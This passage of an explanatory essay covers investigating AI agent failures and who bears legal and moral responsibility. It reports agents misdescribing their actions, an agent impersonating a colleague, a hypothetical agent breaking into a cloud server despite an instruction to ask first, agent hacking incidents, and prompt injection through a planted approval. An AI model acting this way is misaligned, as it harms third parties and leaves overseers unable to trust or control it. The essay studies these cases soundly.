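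These scores depend on human labels, and people disagree about the labels too. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), trained annotators who had to give evidence for each error reached an agreement score of 0.538, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three experts marked every step of 289 runs, and they differed on the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases. They often had different ideas of the right approach. One expert thought the agents should have searched the web first, while another thought they could start by writing code.

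The same disagreement could arise over the food mixer. One expert might blame the search that returned an expired page, and another the payment request that disregarded the current limit. Chen and colleagues mark the later step if that part of the system was supposed to catch the error and missed it. This rule is sensible for repairing software, but it makes the label depend partly on how people divided responsibilities when they designed the system, so a more detailed record would not settle the disagreement.

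According to In and colleagues, earlier tests underrated the models by accepting only one answer. When the researchers asked models several times, the answers covered much of the range of expert opinion. An investigator could likewise ask a model several times to list possible causes, then test each one by replay.

Researchers have also tried to avoid the disagreement by creating failures whose cause they know. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step and then introducing an error. But Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that errors made this way can be too easy to recognise. In the two agent systems that recorded reasoning, a program that counted the words in each step's reasoning, without comparing steps, identified the faulty step in 95% to 100% of runs. Xu and Gao also trained models on one system's labels.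 These models scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error. A high score on such a test is therefore poor evidence that a tool could investigate a real refund.

Sometimes the fault lies outside the agents. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the raw logs of the 58 long runs in Who&When. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's supplier had stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators mostly blamed one of the other agents. A record without the supplier's error messages would hide the filter's role.

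Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs in detail. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Claude, a language model, did the annotation, so the 72% is less certain than the result about the content filter, which came from a simple text search.

To show how errors can combine, Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a separate source, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

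### Whether to believe the agent's own account

If the owner asks Version B why it refunded the food mixer, the model will generate a new explanation from whatever context it has at that point. Because the model writes this explanation after the payment, it may differ from what happened.

Agents can misreport even simple facts. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), an agent ordering a pizza reported that it had added three items to the cart. The participant believed it, but the cart contained two. In the preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the agents' most common error was misdescribing what they had done. For the refund desk, the payment service's records should always take precedence over the agent's summary.

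The reasoning that a model writes before it acts is more useful. Governance staff interviewed by Elsayed and Jones called it a "gold-mine" for debugging, and the METR investigators learned from it that many agents had recognised the Hugging Face attack as out of scope. In Xu and Gao's tests, three models found the faulty step with 56% to 59% accuracy when the record included the agent's reasoning, and removing the reasoning lowered their accuracy by 42 to 46 percentage points. But the researchers who built the test runs had planted the errors, which may have left unusually clear signs in the reasoning.

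An agent's written reasoning may not reflect why it acted, so an investigator should test any reason it gives. If the agent wrote "the customer seems upset, so a quick refund is best", the investigator can rerun the next step repeatedly, with and without that sentence. If the agent pays just as often without it, the sentence probably had little effect on the payment.

A model's answer can also leave out information that its internal calculations contain. When Zheng and colleagues asked a small Qwen model to find the faulty step in the short runs, it was right 12.7% of the time, while a simple classifier that read the model's internal values was right 47.6% of the time. The classifier had learned from other labelled runs in the same dataset, so it may have picked up superficial patterns like the ones Xu and Gao found.

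People can find an agent's account too convincing. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with 12 participants each. In the first, participants working with an agent got the wrong answer in ten of 12 attempts to compare aquarium ticket prices. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a reasonable process. The samples are small, but an investigator who starts with the agent's explanation runs the same risk and would do better to look at the payment first.

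### Logging duties and privacy

The EU's AI Act will require some of these records once its postponed duties for high-risk systems apply. Article 12 requires such systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organisation using the system to keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

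The Act gives a specific list of what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must record the time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. Even this list does not include the model's version or settings, so a company could comply with Article 12 and still lack what it needs to replay a decision. The shop's refund desk is probably not high-risk, so the shop has to decide for itself what to keep.

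A complete record conflicts with privacy because the context contains everything the agent read. For one refund, that may include the customer's address, a complaint that mentions an illness, and other customers' claims and photographs that the agent read to check for fraud. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to hold only the personal data they need, and only for as long as they need it. The people in those other claims have no connection with this refund, and most refunds will never be disputed.

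The shop could keep the full record of every refund for a few months, and longer only if someone disputes the payment or an audit selects it. It should store these records away from the agent, so that old complaints don't end up in new contexts, and log who reads them. Before deleting a record, it could keep a cryptographic commitment to the contents. If a customer later produces a copy of an email, the shop can use the commitment to check whether it is the one the agent read, but it can't use the commitment to recover an email that nobody has kept.

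Removing names and addresses protects people better but weakens the evidence, because the edited context is no longer the one the agent received. While the originals still exist, the investigator can estimate how much the edits change the agent's decisions by running a sample of claims through it with and without them. If the agent pays 40% of the time with the original text and 39% with placeholders, the edited record is probably good enough for that kind of claim. If it pays only 15% of the time with placeholders, the shop has to choose between keeping more personal data and being less able to explain its refunds.

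## Who answers in law

Version B's records may show that it promised a customer £150 without staff approval, but they don't show whether the shop has to keep the promise, or who pays when an agent harms someone who never dealt with the shop. A court would first decide whose action it was, then apply the law of contract, negligence or product liability to determine who bears the loss.

### Whose promise it is

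Article 7 of UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracting covers how an automated system's actions are attributed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, such as the rules of a trading platform, they follow it. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

Suppose the shop's country has adopted the model law, and Version B tells a customer that the shop will refund the full £150 for a coffee machine. The manager refuses to pay more than the £100 the policy allows. If consumer law entitles the customer to the full £150, the shop has to pay it regardless of what the agent wrote. The agent's promise matters when the customer has no such right.

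The shop deployed the agent, set its goal and payment limit, and saves money by using it. UNCITRAL's guide lists deployment, control and benefit among the factors that identify the person with the strongest link to an action. The promise therefore counts as the shop's, not the model supplier's, even if the manager knew nothing about it. The shop may have a claim against the supplier, but the model law leaves this to other rules.

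Under Article 7, the shop can't disown the promise merely because it was unexpected. Ordinary contract law then determines whether such a promise is binding.

### When the customer cannot rely on the promise

Article 8 offers businesses a limited escape from surprises. It is optional, because UNCITRAL assumed that existing law, such as the rules on mistake, could already deal with them. Where a country adopts it, and the parties haven't agreed otherwise, a customer cannot rely on an automated action if two conditions both hold:

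- the business could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the customer knew, or should have known, that the business did not expect it.

The table applies these conditions to three promises by Version B.

| Promise | Could the shop reasonably have expected it? | Should the customer have known it was a surprise? | Can the customer rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £150, the price of the machine | Yes | No | Yes |
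| £15,000 for the same machine | Probably not | Yes | Probably not |
| £200, after the customer plants a false approval in the complaint | Perhaps | Yes | Unclear |

The shop meets neither condition for the £150 refund. It had set the ceiling at £200, and a customer who gets back what they paid has no reason to suspect an error. The planted approval is a harder case. The customer knew that the shop didn't expect it, but prompt injection is a well-known attack, so the shop arguably could have expected it. Article 8 might then not protect the shop from a dishonest customer, and the shop would have to rely on other law, such as the law on fraud.

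The first condition also depends on how broadly a court describes the action. After 1,000 clean tests, the manager can reasonably expect a few overpayments a year but not this particular one. Almost any error is therefore unexpected if the court considers the single payment, but almost none is if it considers overpayments in general. The broader description seems fairer because customers can't see the test results. The shop also wouldn't gain by skipping the tests, since the condition concerns what it could have expected rather than what it did expect.

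Article 8 is easier to apply to an agent than the majority's approach in *Quoine*, because it does not require a court to reconstruct a programmer's intentions.

### An airline's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a promise much like Version B's. Jake Moffatt had to fly to Toronto after his grandmother died. The airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to a page that said the airline did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused.

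Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, plus interest and fees.

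The law firm Dickinson Wright, in *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), expects US courts to reach the same result. That seems likely, but the Moffatt decision comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. It also rests on negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who relies on it and suffers a loss. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on the chatbot's answer but did not treat that answer as a contract.

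This could matter to a customer seeking a refund. If Version B promises £150 and the customer buys a new coffee machine because of it, the customer has relied on the promise. A customer who does nothing before the shop corrects the mistake has probably lost nothing, and would need to show that the promise was binding even without reliance.

### Why the law of agency fits badly

In law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal, and can bind the principal to contracts. The shop's clerk is an agent in this sense. If the manager tells the clerk never to promise more than £100, the clerk has actual authority up to £100, because actual authority comes from what the principal tells the agent.

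The customer at the counter didn't hear that conversation. If the shop puts the clerk there to handle refunds, and the customer reasonably believes the clerk can agree to £150, the clerk has apparent authority and the promise binds the shop. Apparent authority comes from what the principal leads other people to believe.

Apparent authority would carry over to Version B quite easily, because it concerns the shop's conduct and the customer's belief. Actual authority is harder to apply, because its extent depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes, and a court can't sensibly ask what a language model reasonably understood from a £100 policy and a £200 ceiling. The clerk has also agreed to act for the shop, owes it loyalty, and may have to compensate the shop or the customer for exceeding their authority. Version B can't agree to anything and has no money to pay compensation.

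The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, avoids these problems by treating a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Dickinson Wright adds that nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which an "electronic agent" can make a binding contract that no person has reviewed. On this view, Version B's promise of £150 is in effect the shop's promise.

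Dickinson Wright considers the Restatement's position bad for companies. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on "a frolic", pursuing private purposes, but a company can't argue this about a tool.

The position can also help companies, because replacing a clerk with software could make an injured outsider's claim harder to prove. An employer generally has to pay for harm that a clerk carelessly causes at work, even if the employer was careful. A program cannot be careless in the legal sense, so someone harmed by Version B would normally have to prove that a person or company behind it was careless.

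Companies that supply AI can still be legal agents. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US federal court allowed a job applicant to argue that a supplier of AI hiring software had acted as the agent of the employers who used it. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes Senator Mark Warner's discussion draft, which would extend another part of agency law to software. It would place fiduciary duties, meaning duties to act in another's interests, on AI agents that deal with large online platforms on consumers' behalf. In practice, a company would have to answer for any breach of those duties.

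### An agent breaks into a server to book a class

Contracts are less help to outsiders, who have no agreement with the companies involved. They usually have to sue in negligence, which means showing that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused damage that was not too remote. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) applies these elements to a hypothetical case. It summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community and makes no policy recommendations.

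In the example, Alice gives a general-purpose assistant agent access to a document, stored with a cloud company, that contains her card details. She tells the agent to ask her before any high-impact action. She later asks it to sign her up for a popular class that opens at midnight. The cloud service is down for maintenance, so the agent breaks into the company's servers to get the document.

The break-in prolongs the downtime and exposes other customers' documents, and identity thieves use the data to steal from some of those customers. In its written reasoning, the agent described the action as high-impact but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

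#### Duty

Carelessness by anyone who built or used the agent could foreseeably harm the cloud company and its customers. Singapore's courts also require proximity, a close enough relationship between the parties, and here the claimants had no dealings with the company that sold the assistant. If that company owed them a duty, it might owe one to everybody. In favour of a duty, companies intend agents to work at scale across other people's systems, and people already expect software companies to fix security flaws.

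#### Breach

IMDA takes each party's area of control as the starting point for what reasonable care required.

| Party | What it controlled | What reasonable care might have required |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training and built-in safeguards | Training the model to follow instructions and avoid illegal acts, and disclosing known gaps |
| Tool provider | The software that operates the browser | Perhaps blocking known harmful sites, though the tool worked correctly |
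| Assistant company | The agent's design, testing and approval features | Testing whether the agent obeys users, and letting users approve actions |
| Alice | Her instructions and supervision | Telling the agent to ask first, as she did, and perhaps watching it |
| Cloud company | Its own security | Industry-standard protection, which it had, and perhaps measures against agents |

The working group suggested judging Alice as a "reasonable non-technical user". Requiring her to watch the agent all night would defeat the purpose of having one.

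Safeguards cost money, so the law can't require every one of them. A formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 US case about a barge that broke loose, gives a rough way to decide. In a slightly adapted form, leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < (p₀ − p₁) × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the loss from an accident, and p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities of an accident without and with the precaution. Suppose a break-in would cost outsiders £1 million, and the assistant company could add a check for £30,000 a year. If the check reduces the yearly risk from 5% to 1%, it prevents an average loss of £40,000, so the company should add it. If it reduces the risk only to 3%, it prevents £20,000, and leaving it out is not careless. The difficulty with agents is that nobody may know p₀ or p₁, especially for behaviour that no test has yet revealed.

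#### Causation

The claimants then have to show that the breach caused their loss. The agent's written reasoning suggests that clearer instructions from Alice would have made no difference, because the agent had noted her instruction and acted against it. But a court shouldn't rely on that reasoning alone.

Reruns could provide better evidence. A civil court usually asks whether the harm would more likely than not have been avoided without the breach. In the food mixer example, at least 75% of the payments depended on the expired policy page, and even the low end of the confidence interval, 53%, is above 50%. A court that accepted the method could therefore find that the page was a cause.

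The cloud company would have trouble running such an experiment, because the assistant company and the developer hold the records and the model. Some members of the working group thought courts could adapt to this, as they have with other complicated evidence. Others thought a claimant might find it almost impossible to locate the fault, particularly if it lay in the training data.

#### Foreseeability

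The type of harm has to be foreseeable, but the way it happened generally does not. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The defendant was liable because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

IMDA applies the same distinction to a trading agent that steals from other users' accounts. The company may not have foreseen theft, but it could have foreseen that the agent would lose people money. In Alice's case, whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how it is described. Financial loss from an assistant with a payment card is easy to foresee, but a cyberattack on a storage company is an extreme escalation from booking classes. Some members argued that everyone now knows agents behave unexpectedly, so even unexpected actions are foreseeable. On that view,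 the foreseeability requirement would exclude almost nothing, and the paper notes that a court would still need a defined type of harm.

Everyone in the example may have taken reasonable care. The negligence claim would then fail, and the cloud company and its customers would bear losses they could have done little to prevent.

### Paying without fault

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful. Courts have long imposed it for some dangerous activities. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the reservoir's owner had to pay without proof of negligence. Some members of the Singapore group found the case a useful analogy for an agent that escapes its instructions, but others hesitated to class agents as dangerous things.

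In the example of the assistant company, when the extra check cut the yearly risk only from 5% to 3%, the company could leave it out without being negligent, and outsiders would bear an average loss of £50,000 a year. Under strict liability the company would pay that £50,000. It still wouldn't add the check, because the check and the remaining compensation would cost £30,000 each, or £60,000 in total. But the price of the assistant would reflect the harm it does, and the company would have a reason to stop offering it for uses where the harm exceeds the benefit.

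The Singapore group's main objections were that open-ended liability might keep careful companies out of the market, because harm from agents can spread widely, and that users might take less care if somebody else always paid. Some members worried that developers would also take less care, since careful and careless ones would be treated alike. That objection is weaker than it looks, because a careful developer causes fewer accidents and so pays less.

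IMDA mentions several compromises, including capping damages, restricting liability to high-risk uses or consumer products, and limiting how far liability extends along the chain of effects. In another, one company compensates the victims at once and then recovers contributions from the others. This would spare the victims a long technical dispute, although somebody would have to decide which company pays first.

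### The EU's product liability directive

EU Directive 2024/2853 imposes strict liability for some of this harm. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects without proof of fault. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by that date, and claimants will rely on those national laws. States keep some choices, including whether to let manufacturers argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

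A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive's preamble says that a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe, so the assistant company's notice that its agent "may sometimes take unexpected actions" would not be enough. The developer of a defective model inside the assistant can also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component.

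The rules on disclosure and proof address the problem the Singapore group disagreed about. Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breached mandatory safety requirements intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
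- an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. Good records would help it do so, which gives developers a reason to keep them.

Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data, with exclusions for property and data used professionally. If Alice's agent had wiped another customer's family photographs, that customer could claim. The directive does not cover the cloud company's downtime, the identity theft victims' purely financial losses, or the shop's £50 overpayment.

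These claims would have to rely on contract or national fault-based law. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### California's law and the bills in Congress

Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Alice lived in California, the assistant company couldn't end the case by saying that the agent broke in on its own.

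AB 316 leaves other defences in place. The company could still argue that its conduct didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly to blame. The law therefore keeps open the question of who is responsible, but it doesn't guarantee that a court will find anyone responsible.

Computer crime law has a similar gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation, and lets victims sue if they lose at least $5,000. Dickinson Wright notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its AI agent was doing. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also finds that existing law may give no clear answer.

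Courts may soon have to decide who is legally responsible for the outcomes of such software. After the 2026 incidents, the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer access law. Florida's attorney general sued the company and Sam Altman personally, and asked for a temporary injunction.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make both operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents, according to Graham (2026) in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that a developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Federal and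 state attorneys general could also sue to stop such hacking.

The rule for operators is less clear from the published accounts. MeriTalk describes an operator who knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" damage, which could mean that the test is the agent's behaviour. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes Hawley as writing that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way", which suggests that the test is the user's conduct. The difference would matter to Alice. She was hardly reckless, since she had told her agent to ask first, but one could easily call the break-in reckless.

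The bill had not passed by 9 November, when Dickinson Wright discussed it. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI laws, but says the scope and timing of those laws are uncertain under a divided government.

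Other proposals concern civil claims. The AI LEAD Act would create a federal product liability claim for harm caused by AI systems (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Some claims are proceeding without new legislation. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot company to go ahead.

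### Contracts that pass the loss on

While legislators consider making developers pay, developers' contracts often place responsibility on customers. In Farrag and Saber's study of coding agents, the terms of service made users responsible for evaluating and using the agents' output. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

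These terms can be reasonable between two informed companies. The shop can accept the risk of overpayments in return for a lower price, because it can limit each payment with a fixed rule. Contracts can also make mistakes cheaper to correct. IMDA gives the example of a company whose agents buy goods and whose staff review the purchases once a week. The company can negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week.

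Consumers rarely negotiate contract terms. Alice had to accept responsibility for the agent's actions or do without the assistant. If every company in the chain disclaims responsibility, the person who knows least about the risk bears it. Laws in Singapore and the UK restrict unfair disclaimers, and the EU directive doesn't let manufacturers use contracts to exclude their liability to injured people.

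A disclaimer also doesn't normally bind outsiders. The cloud company never accepted the assistant company's terms, so those terms can't remove a claim the cloud company would otherwise have, although a court might consider them when deciding what duty the assistant company owed. If the cloud company wins, the assistant company might rely on those terms to try to recover the money from Alice, and unfair terms law would determine whether it could.

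### Where the loss should fall

Lawyers commonly argue that a loss should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented it. For the refund desk, this is the shop. Its manager can lower the payment ceiling to £100 in a few minutes, while the developer can train the model to follow policies more reliably but doesn't know the shop's limits. For the break-in, the developer and the assistant company had far more control than Alice did.

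Control is of limited use without information. A developer may know from its own tests that a model tends to get round obstacles, while a deployer knows which accounts and customers the model will reach. The developer should bear more of the loss if it hides its test results, because the deployer then can't choose suitable safeguards. The deployer should bear more if the developer discloses the results and the deployer ignores them. A general warning that agents are unpredictable shouldn't count as disclosure, because nobody can act on it.

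Another argument is that whoever profits from a risky activity should pay for its accidents. This supports liability for the shop, which saves on wages, and for companies that charge for agents. It is less helpful in dividing a loss between them, since both profit, and it gives little reason to hold someone liable for publishing a model for free. Alice benefits too, but a place in a class is worth little compared with the cost of a data breach.

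The ability to insure is a reason to hold companies liable rather than consumers, but it isn't clearly a reason to hold developers liable rather than deployers. Suppose 10,000 shops each have a 1% chance a year of losing £10,000 because of an agent's mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 100 will happen each year, and the total loss will average £1 million and usually stay between £0.8 million and £1.2 million. An insurer can cover this by charging each shop a little over £100 a year.

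If all the shops use the same model and a fault in it affects them all at once, the average loss is still £1 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and £100 million in the other. It would need large reserves and might refuse cover. Moving the liability to the developer would not reduce this risk, but the developer, unlike the 10,000 shops, could correct the fault for everyone.

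These arguments support different rules for different claimants. An outsider should be able to claim from one company that the law has named in advance, probably the one that deployed the agent or sold it to the consumer. That company should be able to recover a share from the developer if the fault lay in the model, whatever the terms of their contract on claims by outsiders. Consumers like Alice should pay only for harm caused by their own careless instructions. A cap on liability would make the insurance affordable, but the cloud company's customers would again bear any losses above it.

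## Whether anyone is morally responsible for an unforeseen action

Strict liability can make a company pay for harm even if nobody deserves blame. Whether anyone deserves blame is a separate question, and it is hardest to answer when everyone took reasonable care and the agent still did something unexpected.

Suppose a customer writes to the shop that a £60 toaster is "so good it should be illegal". Version B treats this as a report of an unlawful product and refunds the £60. The payment tool allows the refund because the purchase was recent and the amount is below the tool's ceiling, which the manager has since lowered to £100. The supplier had tested the model, and the manager had tested the desk on complaints and on messages that contained no request. The customer was only trying to be nice, and neither the customer, the supplier nor the manager expected a refund.

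### Matthias's argument

The philosopher Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in cases like this there may be nobody whom others can justly hold responsible. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an action only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to choose differently.
2. Nobody has enough knowledge of, or control over, some of the actions of a learning machine.
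3. Therefore nobody is responsible for those actions.

Moral responsibility is conventionally thought to require knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people tend to excuse someone who could not have known that their action would lead to harm.

Matthias thinks responsibility for an ordinary machine is divided between the manufacturer and the operator according to the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns their house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

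No manual can fully describe how a learning machine will behave. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had changed its own settings since installation. It learns by trial and error, so its designer has to permit some errors. Matthias considers such machines too useful to give up, and concludes that morality and the law must address the gap in responsibility.

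Version B differs from the lift in that its model does not normally learn from the claims it handles. This hardly weakens the argument, which requires only that nobody can predict or control the action. Version B is unpredictable because it responds to text nobody has seen before.

### Testing the argument on the toaster

As in law, what the manager foresaw depends on how one describes the action. The manager expected some wrongful refunds, but not this one. Responsibility can't require foresight of the exact event. Otherwise, a driver who hit a cyclist while reading a text message would not be responsible, because they hadn't expected to hit that particular cyclist.

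But the driver is to blame for being careless, and nobody was careless about the toaster. The manager is not careless for knowing that some mistakes will happen, any more than a surgeon is for knowing that some operations fail.

Several people also had some control. The manager let the agent pay without staff approval and capped each payment at £100. The supplier shaped the model through training, and the customer chose the words of the message. But none of them decided how the model would interpret the joke. Matthias's premise about control therefore holds for the misreading but not for the size of the loss, which the manager had limited.

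The conclusion depends on what "responsible" means. Matthias begins with two meanings. A responsible person is either someone who should be able to explain their intentions and beliefs when asked, or someone who is a fair target for reactions such as resentment and praise. It would be unfair to resent the manager for the toaster refund, but the manager can still explain why the shop uses an agent, how it tested the agent and why it set the limit at £100. So there may be nobody to blame for this payment, but the argument doesn't rule out that someone has to explain it.

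### Answering for the risk

A common reply to Matthias is that people who knowingly deploy an unreliable system are responsible for the risk, if not for each mistake. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a military commander who sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it unlawfully kills civilians. If the commander had enough knowledge and training, the system's unpredictability is no excuse, because the commander knew about it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find it harder to apply this reasoning to developers, who have less power over such decisions.

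The manager of the refund desk also took a risk. The tests could not rule out 150 wrongful refunds a year. At £60 each, these would cost the shop £9,000, while having staff handle all 50,000 claims at six minutes each would take 5,000 hours. The risk seems reasonable, especially as the shop bears the loss itself. It would be much less reasonable if the 150 mistakes were wrongful refusals and fell mostly on customers who write poor English, because those customers never agreed to the risk. A manager who knew of that pattern and accepted it would deserve blame, even without knowing which customers would lose money.

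Matthias anticipated this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without warning of their dangers, but calls this "a different point". He also says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts working almost perfectly, is no guarantee against errors and so cannot be used to decide who is responsible for one. He is right that these are different questions, but it is fairer to judge the manager on the risk, because the manager decided to take it and did not decide to refund the toaster.

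This still leaves the problem philosophers call moral luck. If two managers take the same reasonable risk and only one manager's agent causes serious harm, the managers were equally careful, but most people would still expect an apology from the unlucky one.

Simpson and Müller (2016), whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. A bridge can collapse without anyone deserving blame, and people accept this if the engineers took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would similarly accept blameless accidents with AI, provided that the total risk and the risk to each person were low and the tolerated failure rate was as low as technology allows.

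Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes an answer to the disputed question of what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also worry that a standard based on technical feasibility would leave the decision to engineers, who may judge their own work too kindly. This is a good objection to the proposed standard, but it doesn't show that blameless accidents are impossible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some gaps in blame are unavoidable.

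### Control that belongs to an organisation

Matthias looks for control in a particular person, such as the programmer or the operator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for it in the whole arrangement of people, software and procedures. They call it "meaningful human control" and, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain, they set two conditions for it:

- **Tracking:** the arrangement responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
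- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the design or use of the system understands what it can and cannot do. This person also knows that others may hold them responsible for its behaviour, and is able to fulfil that role.

The conditions don't require a person to supervise every action. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci suggest that a self-driving car could meet them without a supervisor if it keeps to its own lane, can read the signs, and drives in fairly predictable traffic. They doubt that current machines could meet the conditions on a battlefield.

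The manager wants to refund customers who have faulty goods and want their money back, but the agent failed to track this reason when it refunded the toaster. The shop as a whole could have tracked it by asking the customer to confirm the claim before paying, since the customer would have said there was no claim. Tracing depends on whether the manager understood that the agent might misread a joke and had the authority to add this step. If the owner had told the manager that the agent was as reliable as a clerk, tracing would fail, and the owner would have more to explain.

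A company could pretend to satisfy tracing by naming someone who has no real power, and that person would become a moral crumple zone. The tracing condition formally excludes this, because the person must be able to do the job, but someone has to check that they can. Tracking can also widen an inquiry. After an Uber car in automated mode ran over a pedestrian, the legal process relied on what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider a narrow idea of control. Their approach would also examine the company and the regulators.

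Meaningful human control is mainly a guide to designing the system. If the shop satisfied both conditions and the agent still made a bizarre payment, someone would be well placed to explain it but might have done nothing wrong. The approach reduces the number of cases in which no one is to blame, but doesn't eliminate them.

### Whether there is a gap at all

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard rejects the idea that technology creates a special responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If people can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If they can't, and the machine is not a fit subject for blame, there is still no gap, because it was a mistake to demand a culprit. In that second case, looking for someone to blame for the toaster refund would be like looking for someone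 to blame for lightning.

Defenders of the gap can answer that the mistake, unlike a lightning strike, followed from the shop's choice. By using an agent instead of a clerk, the shop gave up having someone who could explain the mistake, apologise and learn from it. "Gap" is a reasonable name for that loss, even if nobody deserves blame. But Tigard's argument shows that the loss doesn't entitle anyone to find a scapegoat.

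*Find the Gap* agrees with Tigard that people often hold one another responsible despite limited knowledge and control. If those limits alone removed responsibility, human responsibility would make no sense either. But the paper finds that Tigard does not clearly explain what justifies holding people responsible. It draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who argue that the practice is justified partly because it helps people become more responsible. This is a good reason to question the manager about the toaster, since the manager may then add a confirmation step. It is a weaker reason to blame the manager, because someone who was already careful has less to learn from blame.

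*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* describes demanding reasons for a decision as a way to find out who is responsible. An owner can ask without first knowing who was at fault. The answers may show that a manager ignored a warning, or that a supplier never gave one.

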